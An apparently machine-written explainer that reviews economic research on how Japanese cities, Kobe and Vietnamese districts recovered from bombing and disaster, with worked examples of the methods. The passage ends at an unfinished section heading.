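# How fast cities recover from wartime destruction, and what this implies for losses caused by advanced AI

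## What counts as a city recovering from destruction?

A bombed or burned city recovers by regaining its people, its income and its place among other cities. Economists study this mostly through the air campaigns of the twentieth century, which flattened some places and left others in the same country nearly untouched, so researchers can follow both groups through later censuses. In the best-known case, Allied bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed almost half of their structures, about 2.2 million buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) reported that the typical city returned to its former size relative to other cities within 15 years of the war's end.

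Many planners had expected cities to be far more fragile. As Invention & Technology's *Why Cities Don’t Die* (1990) recounts, the American air officer Muir Fairchild lectured in 1939 that some fifteen plants produced most of the New York region's electricity, and that their loss would take nine to eighteen months to remedy. Without them the trains, water pumps and cold stores would stop. Then in July 1943 British raids destroyed 56 percent of Hamburg's housing in two days and nights and left 900,000 people homeless. Within days the city had mail and transport links again, and more electricity than it needed. (A surplus is easier to reach, of course, when so many of the customers have lost their homes.)

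If cities rebuild so readily after wartime destruction, physical damage from advanced AI might be easier to repair than damage to institutions or shared knowledge. Whether this follows depends partly on what researchers measured when they reported that a city had recovered.

### Level, path and relative position

Recovery of level means a place regains the population or income it had before the destruction. Recovery of path means it reaches the population or income it would have had by then without the destruction. Relative recovery means it regains its position compared with undamaged places in the same country, whatever happened to the country as a whole.

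Suppose a city of 200,000 people is growing by 2 percent a year until war cuts its population to 120,000, after which it grows by 5 percent a year. It regains its old population when 120,000 × 1.05^t = 200,000, which gives t = ln(200/120) / ln(1.05), or about 10.5 years. Without the war, it would have had about 246,000 people by then. It reaches the population it would have had without the war when 120,000 × 1.05^t = 200,000 × 1.02^t, which gives t = ln(200/120) / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 17.6 years. That population is about 284,000.

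Even at that point, the city has not made up for its earlier losses. Over the 17.6 years, the gap between the two curves adds up to roughly 870,000 person-years. If the curves measured income instead, the total shortfall would equal more than four years of the city's pre-war income. Later growth does not make up for that loss or bring back the dead, even though births and newcomers can restore the population count.

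Suppose the city had resumed its old 2 percent growth from 120,000, without a faster rebound. It would still have passed 200,000 after about 26 years, which could have been called a recovery, but it would have stayed 40 percent below its old growth path permanently. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, call this pattern "no recovery". It is one of four that economists have proposed for incomes after a natural disaster. In the other three, income returns to its old trend, dips and then rises above the trend as modern equipment replaces old, or gets an early boost from the disaster itself.

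A place can also return to the path it would have followed without the destruction while remaining below its earlier level. *Measuring disaster recovery* (Cheng, Ganapati and Ganapati, 2015) applied both tests to new housing in the American counties that Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. Housing conditions had not returned to what they were before the storm, but they had reached the level estimated for the counties if the storm had not happened. Both results can hold if housebuilding there would have declined anyway.

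### Estimating a city that never existed

The path a city would have followed without the destruction is a counterfactual. If someone takes a pill for a headache and feels better two hours later, for example, whether the pill worked depends on how they would have felt by then without it. Nobody can observe that, so the best available substitute is other people with similar headaches who took nothing.

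One way to estimate how a disaster affected a city is to compare it with similar cities. *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster* (duPont, Noy and colleagues, 2015) does this for Kobe, the Japanese port that an earthquake wrecked in 1995. Comparing Kobe with its own past would have mixed the earthquake's effects with those of Japan's long recession, which had begun a few years earlier. The paper instead uses a "synthetic" Kobe, a weighted average of distant cities whose combined record matched Kobe's before 1995. For population, the weights were 45 percent Kitakyushu, 40 percent Sapporo, 14 percent Nagoya and 1 percent Yokohama. The estimated effect is the gap between the real and synthetic cities after 1995.

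Fifteen years after the earthquake, Kobe's population was only about 2 percent below the synthetic estimate of what it would have been otherwise. When the researchers ran the same procedure on places that had suffered no earthquake, they found gaps of similar size, so the 2 percent may be ordinary variation. Income, however, stayed below its synthetic estimate for more than fifteen years. *What Happened to Kobe* (DuPont and Noy 2012) puts the shortfall in output per person at 13 percent in 2007. Other economists using data for whole prefectures have disagreed about whether there was a lasting loss, which suggests that the result depends on the choice of comparison.

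### The limits of comparing places within one country

Most of the bombing studies compare heavily bombed places with lightly bombed or untouched ones under the same government. This helps because the places share laws, currency and statistics, but the comparison does not measure anything the war did to all of them equally.

If the war in the example also slowed every undamaged city from 2 percent growth to 1 percent, the damaged city, growing at 5 percent, would regain its old position relative to the others after about 13 years. It would then have 228,000 people, compared with the 260,000 it would have had in peace. Its relative recovery would be complete, but every city in the country would be 12 percent below its peacetime path. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, which would not have changed if the war had reduced the population of every place in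 Japan by a tenth.

In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 Vietnamese districts and found no robust lasting harm from bombing by 2002. But they note that Vietnam's economic performance without the war "cannot be observed or estimated" by comparing districts. They also report that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They rightly call it speculative to infer a national loss from this gap, because the three countries differ in much besides the war. Estimating national losses requires comparisons across countries or over time. For example, Mueller (2012), in *Growth Dynamics*, estimated that the average civil war costs 18 percent of output.

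Spillovers between damaged cities and the places they are compared with can also bias estimates of recovery in either direction. After the Kobe earthquake people moved east, and the nearby city of Nishinomiya ended up with an estimated 10 percent more inhabitants than it would have had without the earthquake. Using Nishinomiya as the benchmark would have exaggerated Kobe's loss, because part of the gap was people who had moved next door. duPont and colleagues therefore excluded the whole surrounding region from their comparison cities. In Vietnam the state put extra investment into heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s. If that money came at the expense of other districts, the gap closed partly because the comparison districts did worse.

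### Separating the bombs from the choice of targets

Bombers did not pick their targets at random. If they favoured places that were growing fast anyway, those places would have grown quickly after the war for reasons unrelated to recovery, and the damage would look more temporary than it was. Researchers deal with this by using an instrumental variable, a factor that changed how heavily a place was bombed but affected its later growth only through the bombing.

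Private tutoring poses the same problem. Parents often hire tutors for children who are struggling, so tutored children may have lower marks than the rest even if tutoring helps. Suppose a school hands out tutoring vouchers by lottery, 60 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers get a tutor, and the winners' marks average 2 points higher. Winning raised the share of pupils with a tutor by 40 percentage points and the average mark by 2 points, so tutoring raised marks by an average of 2 / 0.4 = 5 points among pupils whose tutoring depended on the draw. This estimate is valid only if winning affected marks through tutoring alone, which might not be true if winners also received free textbooks.

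In Vietnam, distance from the border between North and South serves the same purpose as the lottery. The 1954 Geneva Accords set the border at the 17th parallel after hard bargaining, in which the United States pushed for a line farther north and the Soviet Union for one farther south. The heaviest bombing later fell near that border. Miguel and Roland argue that its placement at 17 degrees, rather than 16 or 18, was arbitrary with respect to the nearby districts, so they use distance from it to isolate the effect of the bombs. The textbook worry applies here too, because the border drew heavy fighting of all kinds, and distance from it may capture the effects of more than the bombing.

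### What the common yardsticks miss

Population is the easiest thing to measure, and for many older cases there is little other data, but a city's total can recover while much else changes. Chang (2010), in *Urban disaster recovery*, found that Kobe regained its pre-earthquake population in ten years, but people had shifted away from the older urban core, residents were older than those of comparable cities, and the economy had settled about 10 percent below its earlier level. Tokyo recovered as a city from the firebombing of 1945, but according to Smith, in *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the worst-hit neighbourhoods still did somewhat worse on social and economic measures decades later. They were also less likely to have registered a neighbourhood association, a common sign of local social ties. These differences were modest, and some varied from year to year, but a city-wide population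 count could not have detected them.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a flawed measure of recovery, because it counts rebuilding but not the loss of existing buildings. GDP is the value of what an economy produces in a given period, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) records destroyed assets in a separate account instead of deducting them from GDP. Rebuilding counts as production, and the BEA notes that a disaster may stimulate construction after an initial dip in spending. A country can therefore report healthy growth while it replaces the many houses it lost. Chang found that reconstruction boosted Kobe's economy for three to four years before it settled at a lower level, so a study that stopped in the third year could easily have overstated the recovery.

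Consumption, meaning what households use up or spend, is a closer measure of how people live. But families can maintain it for a time by selling possessions or borrowing, and aid can maintain it for longer. Poverty rates measure the share of people below a line, so they don't reflect losses that leave people on the same side of it. The rate stays the same when a shopkeeper drops from comfort to just above the line, or when a labourer already below it becomes poorer.

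A more serious limitation of consumption per person, income per person and the poverty rate is that they cover only survivors. If a tenth of a town dies and each survivor consumes as much as before, consumption per person does not fall.

### What a city can lose

A city's physical capital is its buildings, machines and roads. Its people matter in their own right, and they also carry human capital, the skills, knowledge and health that leave with them when they flee and are lost when they die. Institutions are the rules and organisations, such as courts, property law and government, that people use to coordinate and settle disputes. People also share knowledge and trust. A society suffers epistemic loss when it becomes less able to produce, keep, check and share reliable knowledge, which can happen even if every expert survives unharmed.

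In economists' standard model, losing physical capital has a different long-run effect from damage to institutions. Miguel and Roland write a district's output as Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is physical capital, L is the labour force, α sets the relative weight of the two, and A scales how much output the district gets from both. (They leave out human capital for simplicity.) Bombs reduce K, which in this model doesn't change the economy's long-run level of output, so the district can recover to that level. A change in institutions alters A and therefore the long-run level itself, and they stress that war can raise it as well as lower it. The equation has no separate term for shared knowledge or trust, but they seem to fit best in A.

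The bombing of cities mostly destroyed physical capital. In the 66 Japanese cities, it destroyed two-thirds of productive capacity and the homes of 40 percent of the population, yet deaths averaged only about 1 percent of residents across the 144 cities with any recorded casualties. Populations fell mostly because refugees left, and they kept their skills and could come back. The main exceptions are Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where far larger shares of the population died. Some 750,000 residents of Hanoi, about three-quarters of its population, also left before or during the American raids of 1972, which killed barely 2,000 civilians. The wider war in Vietnam, however, killed millions of civilians, and a study of district living standards in 2002 measures conditions only where the survivors and their children lived.

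## Did Japan's bombed cities return to their earlier growth?

Most of them did, relative to the rest of Japan. Davis and Weinstein estimated that the typical bombed city had regained its old share of the national population by 1960 and had caught up with its pre-war growth trend by 1965. The evidence is strong that most of the loss disappeared. It is less certain that all of it did, because the 1965 estimate has a wide margin of error and they later found weaker recovery for factories.

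### Why the bombing of Japan makes a good test

To test whether cities recover from a shock, a researcher needs one that was large, hit some cities much harder than others, and then stopped. The air campaign against Japan comes unusually close. It killed about 300,000 people by the American count (Japanese records, which include the missing, give higher figures), and some cities lost as much as half their population as people died or fled. On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 300 B-29 bombers dropped 1.7 kilotons of napalm on Tokyo in three hours. The fires burned sixteen square miles and killed at least 80,000 people. Over the whole war, Tokyo lost 50.8 percent of its built-up area, close to the median of 50.9 percent for the 66 targeted cities.

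Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. About 80 percent of them, with 37 percent of the urban population, were virtually untouched, meaning they had fewer than 100 casualties. The reasons often had little to do with a city's economic prospects. American planners spared Kyoto because of its historical significance and reserved Niigata and Kitakyushu as possible atomic bomb targets. Sapporo was largely out of range. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki only because cloud hid the primary target, Kokura. Luck also affected the damage in firebombed cities. In Nagoya, early raids burned gaps that kept later fires from spreading.

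The shock was also brief. American bombers could do little damage to Japan until the United States captured the Mariana Islands, and the heaviest attacks came in the last five months of the war. The bombing left intact each city's natural advantages, such as a harbour, river or plain. The only possible exceptions were Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because of lingering radiation.

### Estimating how much of the loss lasted

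Davis and Weinstein work with s, the natural logarithm of a city's share of Japan's population. They treat it as the sum of a long-run value Ω, which differs from city to city, and a temporary deviation ε:

s(t) = Ω + ε(t)

Some of the deviation carries over into the next period, when a new shock ν also arrives:

ε(t+1) = ρ·ε(t) + ν(t+1)

The persistence parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0, a shock has gone completely by the next period, and if ρ is 0.25, a quarter of it remains. If ρ is 1, the whole shock remains and the city's share follows a random walk. Putting the two equations together gives the city's growth in the period after a shock:

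s(t+1) − s(t) = (ρ − 1)·ν(t) + other terms

The other terms are new shocks after the war and the remaining effects of shocks before it. So if we know how hard the war hit each city, we can estimate ρ − 1 by comparing that shock with the city's growth afterwards. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities made up none of the lost ground, −0.5 half of it, and −1 all of it.

The natural measure of the wartime shock to a city is its population growth between 1940 and 1947, since Japan postponed its 1945 census of cities to 1947. But factors other than bombing also affected that growth, since a town that had boomed in the late 1930s might have shrunk in the 1940s anyway as the boom wore off. Davis and Weinstein therefore use two instrumental variables, buildings destroyed per resident and deaths per resident (counting the missing as dead). They first predict each city's wartime growth from these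 two variables, then relate its postwar growth to the predicted growth alone.

Building losses account for nearly all of the estimated effect of bombing on cities' wartime growth. A city that lost one building for every eight residents grew by about 0.29 log points less during the war than an undamaged one. The separate effect of deaths is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero, probably because few cities lost more than a few percent of their people. Building losses and deaths together explain 41 percent of the variation in wartime growth.

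Suppose bombing left a city 0.30 log points below where it would otherwise have been in 1947, or about 26 percent smaller (e^−0.30 ≈ 0.74). Multiplying 0.30 by each estimated coefficient gives the extra growth we should expect after the war. All three estimates below account for government spending on reconstruction.

| Period and controls | Coefficient (standard error) | Extra growth after a 0.30 shortfall | Share of the loss regained, 95% range |
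|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–60 | −1.048 (0.097) | 0.314 | 86–124% |
| 1947–60, allowing for pre-war growth | −0.759 (0.094) | 0.228 | 57–94% |
| 1947–65, allowing for pre-war growth | −1.027 (0.163) | 0.308 | 71–135% |

The well-known claim that cities recovered within 15 years rests on the top row. That estimate does not account for the possibility that bombers hit fast-growing cities harder, and those cities tended to grow quickly after the war as well. Adding pre-war growth to the regression shrinks the coefficient from −1.048 to −0.759, which suggests that this happened to some extent.

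In 1960, the city in the example would still have been about 7 percent (0.072 log points) below its expected position. It would have regained its old share of the population but not yet returned to its earlier growth path relative to other cities. Even the top of the 95 percent range for this estimate falls short of full recovery.

By 1965 the predicted extra growth is 0.308, slightly more than the original loss of 0.30. But the standard error has also grown, to 0.163, so the 95 percent range for the coefficient runs from about −1.35 to −0.71. At the weak end of that range, the city regains only 0.212, so 29 percent of the loss remains and the city is still about 8 percent too small.

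If the gap had kept closing at the steady rate implied by the 1960 estimate, about 14 percent of it would have been left in 1965. The data are consistent with both that outcome and a complete recovery, but they firmly reject a random walk, under which the coefficients would be close to zero. So the cities made up most of the loss within twenty years of the war, and may well have made up all of it.

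Davis and Weinstein left Kure out of these figures. Its population had risen by 50 percent between 1925 and 1940 as Japan built up a naval arsenal there. American bombers hit the city heavily, and after the war it shrank back to its earlier size because demand for warships had almost vanished. Excluding Kure is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of bombing alone, but its decline shows that a city can stay smaller after a war when the reason for its growth has disappeared, even if people rebuild the houses.

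### Were people just going home?

The refugees complicate this result. If they simply went back home, their return is weak evidence about whether a city can replace people it has lost for good. *The Geography of Wartime Demographic Change*, a study of Japan's prefectures between 1944 and 1947, cites estimates that 8 to 10 million people moved from the cities to the countryside. Osaka's population fell from 2.88 million in 1944 to 1.10 million in 1945, after the raids, and was back up to 1.56 million in 1947, according to *The far-reaching effects of bombing on fertility in mid-20th century Japan* (Inoue and Igarashi, 2023).

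Davis and Weinstein point out that the war left Japan's ground transport largely intact. By 1947 anyone who had fled could have returned, if there was housing and work to return to. The people who were going to rush home had therefore already done so, and the measured shock leaves them out. This argument has some force, but the condition about housing and work matters a great deal in a city that has lost half its buildings. Osaka in 1947 still had only 54 percent of its 1944 population, and many of the absent may have been waiting for somewhere to live.

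Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test of recovery. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed over two-thirds of the city's built-up area and immediately killed 20.8 percent of its population, according to the data Davis and Weinstein use. The Nagasaki bomb was nearly twice as powerful, but it missed its target by a wide margin and hills sheltered part of the city, so it killed 8.5 percent of the population. Survivors and newcomers also had reasons to stay away. Many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and other cities of similar size were close enough to absorb the population.

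Both cities nevertheless returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took about 50% longer than the typical city. The evidence for this is a graph of the two cities rather than a statistical test. Returning evacuees could account for much of the rebound here too, especially in Nagasaki, where more than 90% of residents survived the bomb. But Hiroshima must have regained the last fifth of its old population through births and newcomers. Most residents of both cities survived, so neither case shows how a city recovers when most of its people die.

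The newcomers had to come from somewhere, and post-war Japan had an unusual supply of them. *The Geography of Wartime Demographic Change* reports that about 6.6 million soldiers and civilians returned from overseas after 1945, many of them from the territories that Japan had lost. Repatriation made up roughly 45 percent of the country's population growth between 1945 and 1950. (Some of the returning soldiers had of course lived in Japan before the war, so they were not all additional people.)

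The same study projects each prefecture's 1920–40 population growth forward and compares the projections with actual counts. In 1947, Tokyo and Osaka prefectures were still below their projected populations, while a ring of rural prefectures near the big cities was more than 20 percent above. So at the start of Davis and Weinstein's recovery period, the countryside had many people who might move to a city.

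The regressions contain no measure of repatriation. If returnees later settled in bombed and spared cities in equal proportion, the omission would not affect the comparison. If they favoured bombed cities because the rebuilding offered work, they contributed to the recovery, and a country without such an inflow might recover more slowly. The prefecture counts stop in 1947, too early to show which happened. My guess is that repatriation affected how fast the bombed cities recovered more than whether they recovered, but this is hard to check.

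### Money, targets and neighbours

Davis and Weinstein found that government reconstruction spending aimed at particular places had only a modest effect on cities' recovery. A city one standard deviation above the average in such spending per head was 2.2 percent larger in 1960. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55 and 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and the spending explains less than one percentage point of that growth. Japanese regional policy favoured rural areas, so the money did not go mainly to the damaged places. The four cities that received the most per head were small northern ones that American bombers had never targeted.

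These figures leave out most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies, which were available regardless of location. Bombed cities might have needed this help to rebuild. Because all the cities had access to it, comparing them can't show how they would have fared without it.

The choice of targets is less of a worry. Inoue and Igarashi describe an American list of 180 Japanese cities, ranked by their 1940 population, which the bombers generally worked through from the top. This supports Davis and Weinstein's view that the planners did not pick cities for their growth rates. But larger cities may also have been growing faster, so a ranking by size could have unintentionally directed more bombs at fast-growing cities. The lower two rows of the table deserve more weight than the top one because they control for pre-war growth.

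Spillovers, which complicated the Kobe estimates, could distort this comparison too. Inoue and Igarashi looked for them in the birth rates of 1,437 towns and villages in the Kinki region, around Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe. None of these places had been bombed, but some were near cities that had been. For every additional thousand air-raid deaths within 15 kilometres, a town or village had 0.245 more births per thousand residents in 1947, when the average was about 32. Heavy raids nearby seem to have raised the post-war birth rate, while light ones seem to have lowered it. They found no significant effect beyond 15 kilometres.

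The distortion to the recovery estimates looks small. Even 10,000 deaths nearby would imply only about 2.5 extra births per thousand residents, which would add 0.25 percent to the population in a year, whereas the bombed city in the earlier example was 26 percent too small. To overturn the result, the effect on births would have to be much larger or longer-lasting, and extend to the spared cities as well as the villages.

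### Did the factories come back too?

A good harbour might help a city regain its population but not its earlier industries, because a harbour does not determine whether a city makes ceramics or machine tools. If firms locate in a city largely because their suppliers and customers are there, severe enough destruction could scatter them permanently. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that an industry or a city could settle at more than one stable size.

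In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) studied 114 cities that had produced 64 percent of Japan's manufactured goods in 1938. They divided output into eight industries: machinery, metals, chemicals, textiles and clothing, processed food, printing, wood products and ceramics. Between 1941 and 1946, national manufacturing output fell by 87 percent. Machinery output fell by 94 percent and processed food by 40 percent.

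Damage also varied between industries in the same city. From 1938 to 1948, Nagoya's machinery output fell by more than 35 percent relative to the same industry nationally, while its ceramics output rose by 21 percent on the same measure. If this shift toward ceramics had lasted, it would have suggested that the bombing had moved Nagoya to a new equilibrium.

There is good evidence that Japanese factories depended on their neighbours, as the theory requires. By July 1945, plants that bombs had hit were producing nearly three-quarters less than at their peak the previous October. Output had fallen by just over half at undamaged plants in bombed cities, but by only a quarter at plants in unbombed cities. The American bombing survey blamed much of the disruption on the loss of small suppliers. Davis and Weinstein argue that broken infrastructure was not the main cause, since water, gas, power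 and railways kept working with few interruptions.

To see how the test works, suppose a city normally makes 10 percent of Japan's metal goods, and its industry recovers fully only if its share stays above a threshold of 6 percent. If bombing cuts the share to 7 percent, it grows back to 10. If bombing cuts it to 5, the industry has too few suppliers and customers nearby, and its share settles at 4. Over the war and the recovery together, the net change is therefore zero for cities that stay above the threshold, then drops abruptly for cities that fall below it. If the industry had only one stable size, the net change would be zero however severe the bombing.

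Davis and Weinstein therefore added each city's growth during the shock (1938–48) to its growth during the recovery (1948–69). They sorted the cities by how large a shock the bombing should have caused, then searched in steps of 5 percent of the sample for points at which the net change jumped. They repeated this for one, two, three and four stable sizes and compared the results using the Schwarz criterion, a score that improves with a model's fit to the data but worsens with each extra parameter. They also required that a heavier blow not lead to a larger city, and that the new lower size lie beyond the threshold, as 4 percent lies beyond 6 in the example.

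This test is more demanding than their 2002 one. In the journal version of *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) explain that the earlier study could have established multiple equilibria if hard-hit cities had typically kept shrinking after the war. But bombing might instead push a city straight down to a new stable size, where it stays, or below that size, after which it grows a little and stops. The later test can detect these cases too.

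The simplest comparison shows no sign of cities getting stuck. In the ten cities that lost the most buildings per resident, at least one for every eight people, the median fall in the city's share of national manufacturing was nearly 25 percent between 1938 and 1948. The median rise over the next 21 years was 40 percent. (The two medians may belong to different cities, but a city with both would have ended up about 5 percent above its old share.)

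In the full test, Davis and Weinstein favoured a single stable size at every level they examined. The details are messier than that sounds:

- **Population.** The Schwarz criterion slightly preferred two stable sizes. But this model implied that cities with any noticeable damage ended up about 10 percent larger than the rest, which isn't what the theory of multiple equilibria predicts, so they rejected it.
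- **Total manufacturing.** The criterion preferred one stable size, by −131 to −134 (higher is better). Under the two-size model, the harder-hit cities ended with a share about 26 percent lower than the others, but the margin of error includes no difference at all. The direct estimate of recovery, comparable to those in the table above, was −0.737 with a standard error of 0.214. So the cities regained about three-quarters of what they had lost, with a 95 percent range from roughly a third to more than all of it.
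- **Individual industries.** The criterion again preferred one stable size, by −451 to −453. Here the estimate of recovery was −0.655, with a standard error of 0.124, which leaves about a third of the loss in place by 1969 and rules out full recovery at the usual standard. Without Hiroshima the figure is −0.747, and full recovery is just within the margin of error.

They conclude that even particular industries returned to their old cities. I think this is right about the general tendency, but the industry results fit a partial recovery at least as well as a complete one. Under the two-size model, the hardest-hit 15 percent of industries in the sample ended with a share of national output about 35 percent below the others, a difference well outside the margin of error.

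Davis and Weinstein reject this model partly because the new stable size, at −0.425 log points, is on the wrong side of the threshold at −0.672. But the standard error on −0.425 is 0.157, so its 95 percent range extends to about −0.73, just past the threshold, and the violation could be due to chance. Their other explanation is that places hit extremely hard take longer to recover. This seems plausible because Hiroshima had the two most extreme observations and recovered its population slowly. Whichever explanation is right, many of the worst-hit industries had still not regained their old position 24 years after the war.

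### How much the test can rule out

The test relies on strong assumptions. One is that the threshold is proportionally the same in every city, so that if a 40 percent loss would permanently shrink manufacturing in Tokyo, it would do the same in Osaka or Himeji. If thresholds differ, a few cities might have crossed theirs and stayed small without this showing in the average. Davis and Weinstein also assume that each city's recovery does not depend on what happens to its neighbours, which they admit is unrealistic. They had too few observations to test each industry separately, but they got much the same result using only the four most geographically concentrated industries, where multiple equilibria seem most likely. Bosker, Brakman and colleagues (2005) have since adapted the method to German cities in *Looking for Multiple Equilibria when Geography Matters*.

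They also acknowledge that some cities and industries declined and then declined further, but they claim these were exceptions to the main pattern. This is a fair position on how cities fare on average, though it's less reassuring to someone worried about a particular city.

A more basic limitation is that if there is a level of destruction beyond which cities don't recover, a study can't find it unless some city passed it. The bombing of Japan was enormous, but much survived. The country's stock of industrial machinery shrank by 34 percent between 1935 and 1945, but losses were only 11 percent for power plants, 7 percent for railways and under 4 percent for bridges. Even in Hiroshima, trains were running again within hours. People still held claims to their land, and most of the trained workers were alive. Davis and Weinstein suggest that the old pattern of activity may have served as a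 focal point for rebuilding, with people returning to a place partly because they expected others to return.

If so, recovery depended on those expectations as well as on the site, and a return to the old pattern does not prove that it was the only possible outcome. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi found that the centre of Hiroshima recovered within five years, but their model of the city also has an equilibrium in which the centre never recovers.

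## Did Vietnam's bombed districts recover?

Miguel and Roland found that by about 2000, Vietnam's heavily bombed districts were no poorer than others with similar geography, even though American aircraft had bombed the country for about ten years. The US Air Force dropped 6.2 million tons of munitions on Indochina, nearly three times its total for the Second World War. Vietnam was also poor and mostly rural, whereas Japan was an industrial country and the worst of its bombing was over in five months.

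This is good evidence that an average amount of bombing left no large gap between districts, but it is weaker evidence about the worst-hit places and could miss losses in individual villages. Le Thy Ha (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, studied villages in the former South Vietnam and found that bombing had cut people's incomes in 2018 by more than half. That estimate is probably too high, but a smaller lasting loss is plausible.

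### Where the bombs fell

Miguel and Roland matched American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets used in 584 districts between 1965 and 1975 with later Vietnamese censuses and household surveys. The average district received 32 of these weapons per square kilometre, but about 70 percent of the total fell on 10 percent of the districts. Many districts received none, and some received more than 500 per square kilometre. In Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Miguel and Roland excluded one tiny district there because it received over 3,000 per square kilometre, far more than any other.

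Vietnam was also poor enough that the damage might last. Its income per person in 1976 was $964 in 2005 dollars, close to Burkina Faso's and among the fifteen lowest in the world. If bombing had left some districts too poor to save and invest, they would have been stuck in a poverty trap and fallen further behind the rest.

The study's instrument, distance from the old border at the 17th parallel, predicts bombing only moderately well. A district one degree of latitude (about 110 kilometres) closer to the border received 17 more bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, with a standard error of 6. This gives an F statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts bombing, of about 8 (17/6, squared). Economists often treat values below 10 as a warning, because with a weak instrument the usual margins of error can be too narrow and a small flaw in the instrument can distort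 the result a lot.

### Living standards by 2002

The table shows how much places with average bombing differed from places with none. The first three rows compare districts and use the instrument. The other rows compare provinces directly, after adjusting for geography and pre-war population density. All the figures come from the 2011 article. The research team reported in 2023 that correcting a mapping error changed the estimates only modestly.

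| Outcome | Effect of average bombing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate, 1999 (average 41%) | +0.8 points | −1.9 to +3.5 |
| Households with electricity, 1999 (average 71%) | +6.1 points | +0.3 to +12.0 |
| Literacy rate, 1999 (average 88%) | +1.3 points | −1.1 to +3.7 |
| People per square kilometre, 1999 (average 465) | +4 | −26 to +34 |
| Consumption per person, 1992/93 | −2.6% | −6.2% to +0.9% |
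| Consumption per person, 2002 | +2.5% | −1.0% to +6.1% |
| Growth in consumption, 1992/93 to 2002 (average 74%) | +10 points | +5 to +14 |

Without the instrument, districts with average bombing had a poverty rate 1.3 percentage points lower than unbombed ones. This doesn't mean that bombing reduced poverty, because the unbombed districts included the poor northwest, which escaped bombing partly because President Johnson's administration did not want to antagonise China by attacking near its border. With the instrument, the poverty rate is 0.8 points higher in districts with average bombing, but the true difference could easily be zero. Districts near the 17th parallel are also far from both Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, so we might expect them to be poorer even without a war. They were not clearly poorer in 1999, which strengthens the case for recovery.

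The one clear difference between districts is that the bombed ones have better access to electricity. Rebuilding may have gone beyond replacing what the bombs destroyed. Miguel and Roland speculate that the government was rewarding areas that had resisted the Americans.

The narrow range for poverty applies only to a district with average bombing. For a district with 200 bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, the same estimate implies a poverty rate 5 percentage points higher, with a range from 12 points lower to 22 points higher. So the study can't rule out severe lasting harm in the kind of district where most of the bombs fell. The district estimates for population density are even less precise, ranging from about 1,700 fewer people per square kilometre to 800 more, compared with an average district density of about 1,700.

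Miguel and Roland also let the effect vary with the intensity of bombing, without using the instrument. In these estimates, poverty falls as the number of bombs increases to about 300 per square kilometre, then starts to rise. They think the rise partly reflects high poverty in Quang Tri, and that extremely intense bombing might have lasting effects, though they call this speculative too.

The number of bombs is also an imperfect measure of the damage. Davis and Weinstein could count destroyed buildings in Japan, but there is no equivalent data for Vietnam's districts. Much of the bombing in the South fell on forest and farmland, where there was little infrastructure to destroy and plants could grow back. A rural district could therefore receive far more explosives than a Japanese city and lose less physical capital.

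### Catching up in the 1990s

Heavily bombed provinces were probably a little poorer than others in 1992/93, although the estimated gap of 2.6 percent is within the margin of error. Over the next decade, consumption grew about 10 percentage points more in a province with average bombing than in an unbombed one, and by 2002 the gap had disappeared. If bombing had created a poverty trap, the heavily bombed provinces would have fallen further behind, so their faster growth is strong evidence against one.

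But the first of those surveys came seventeen years after the war ended. There is no reliable consumption data for individual provinces in the 1970s and 1980s, a period Miguel and Roland call "a sort of statistical black hole", so nobody knows how far living standards fell in the bombed provinces or how many years people spent in poverty before the recovery.

Adult height depends partly on childhood nutrition. People born in the 1960s were about half a centimetre shorter in provinces with average bombing than in unbombed ones. But people born before 1961 were also somewhat shorter in the bombed provinces, so the bombing may not explain the whole difference. The heavily bombed provinces also had more members of veterans' associations in later surveys and perhaps slightly more disabled people.

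State investment probably helped the heavily bombed provinces recover. Between 1981 and 1985, provinces with above-median bombing received an average of 31 percent more state investment per person than the others, and in 1985 they received 50 percent more. Investment in the two groups had been roughly equal in 1976. The gap opened after 1980, once the border conflict with China was over and Vietnam had completed its occupation of Cambodia. A regression for 1985 also associates heavier bombing with more investment, but the result narrowly misses statistical significance even at the 90 percent level. The measured catch-up in consumption came later, after the market reforms of the late 1980s, so the investment may have contributed to it only indirectly.

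### A map two degrees out

Miguel and Roland (2023) reported in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* that they had placed the districts about 2 degrees too far north. They had used the wrong projection, the formula that relates a flat map to the globe, when converting map coordinates to latitude and longitude. The error also put two provinces, Hue and Quang Tri, and 17 districts on the wrong side of the old border.

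The 2-degree error did less harm than one might expect in a study based on distance from a line of latitude, because the regressions also adjust for whether a district was in the North or the South. If every location were recorded exactly 2 degrees too far north, northern districts 3 and 5 degrees from the border would appear to be 5 and 7 degrees away, and southern districts at the same true distances would appear to be 1 and 3 degrees away. The differences in distance between districts on the same side would still be correct, and the instrument relies mainly on those differences.

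The exception is the strip just south of the border, where the shift moved districts across the line. This matters because the strip includes the most heavily bombed province. But it contains a small share of the 584 districts, and the old and corrected distances are very closely related, with an extra degree in the old measure corresponding to 0.901 degrees in the new one (standard error 0.005). Miguel and Roland say that their findings remain "largely unchanged". This is believable for the broad pattern, but small differences in the table above shouldn't be given much weight.

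### Bombing or politics near the border?

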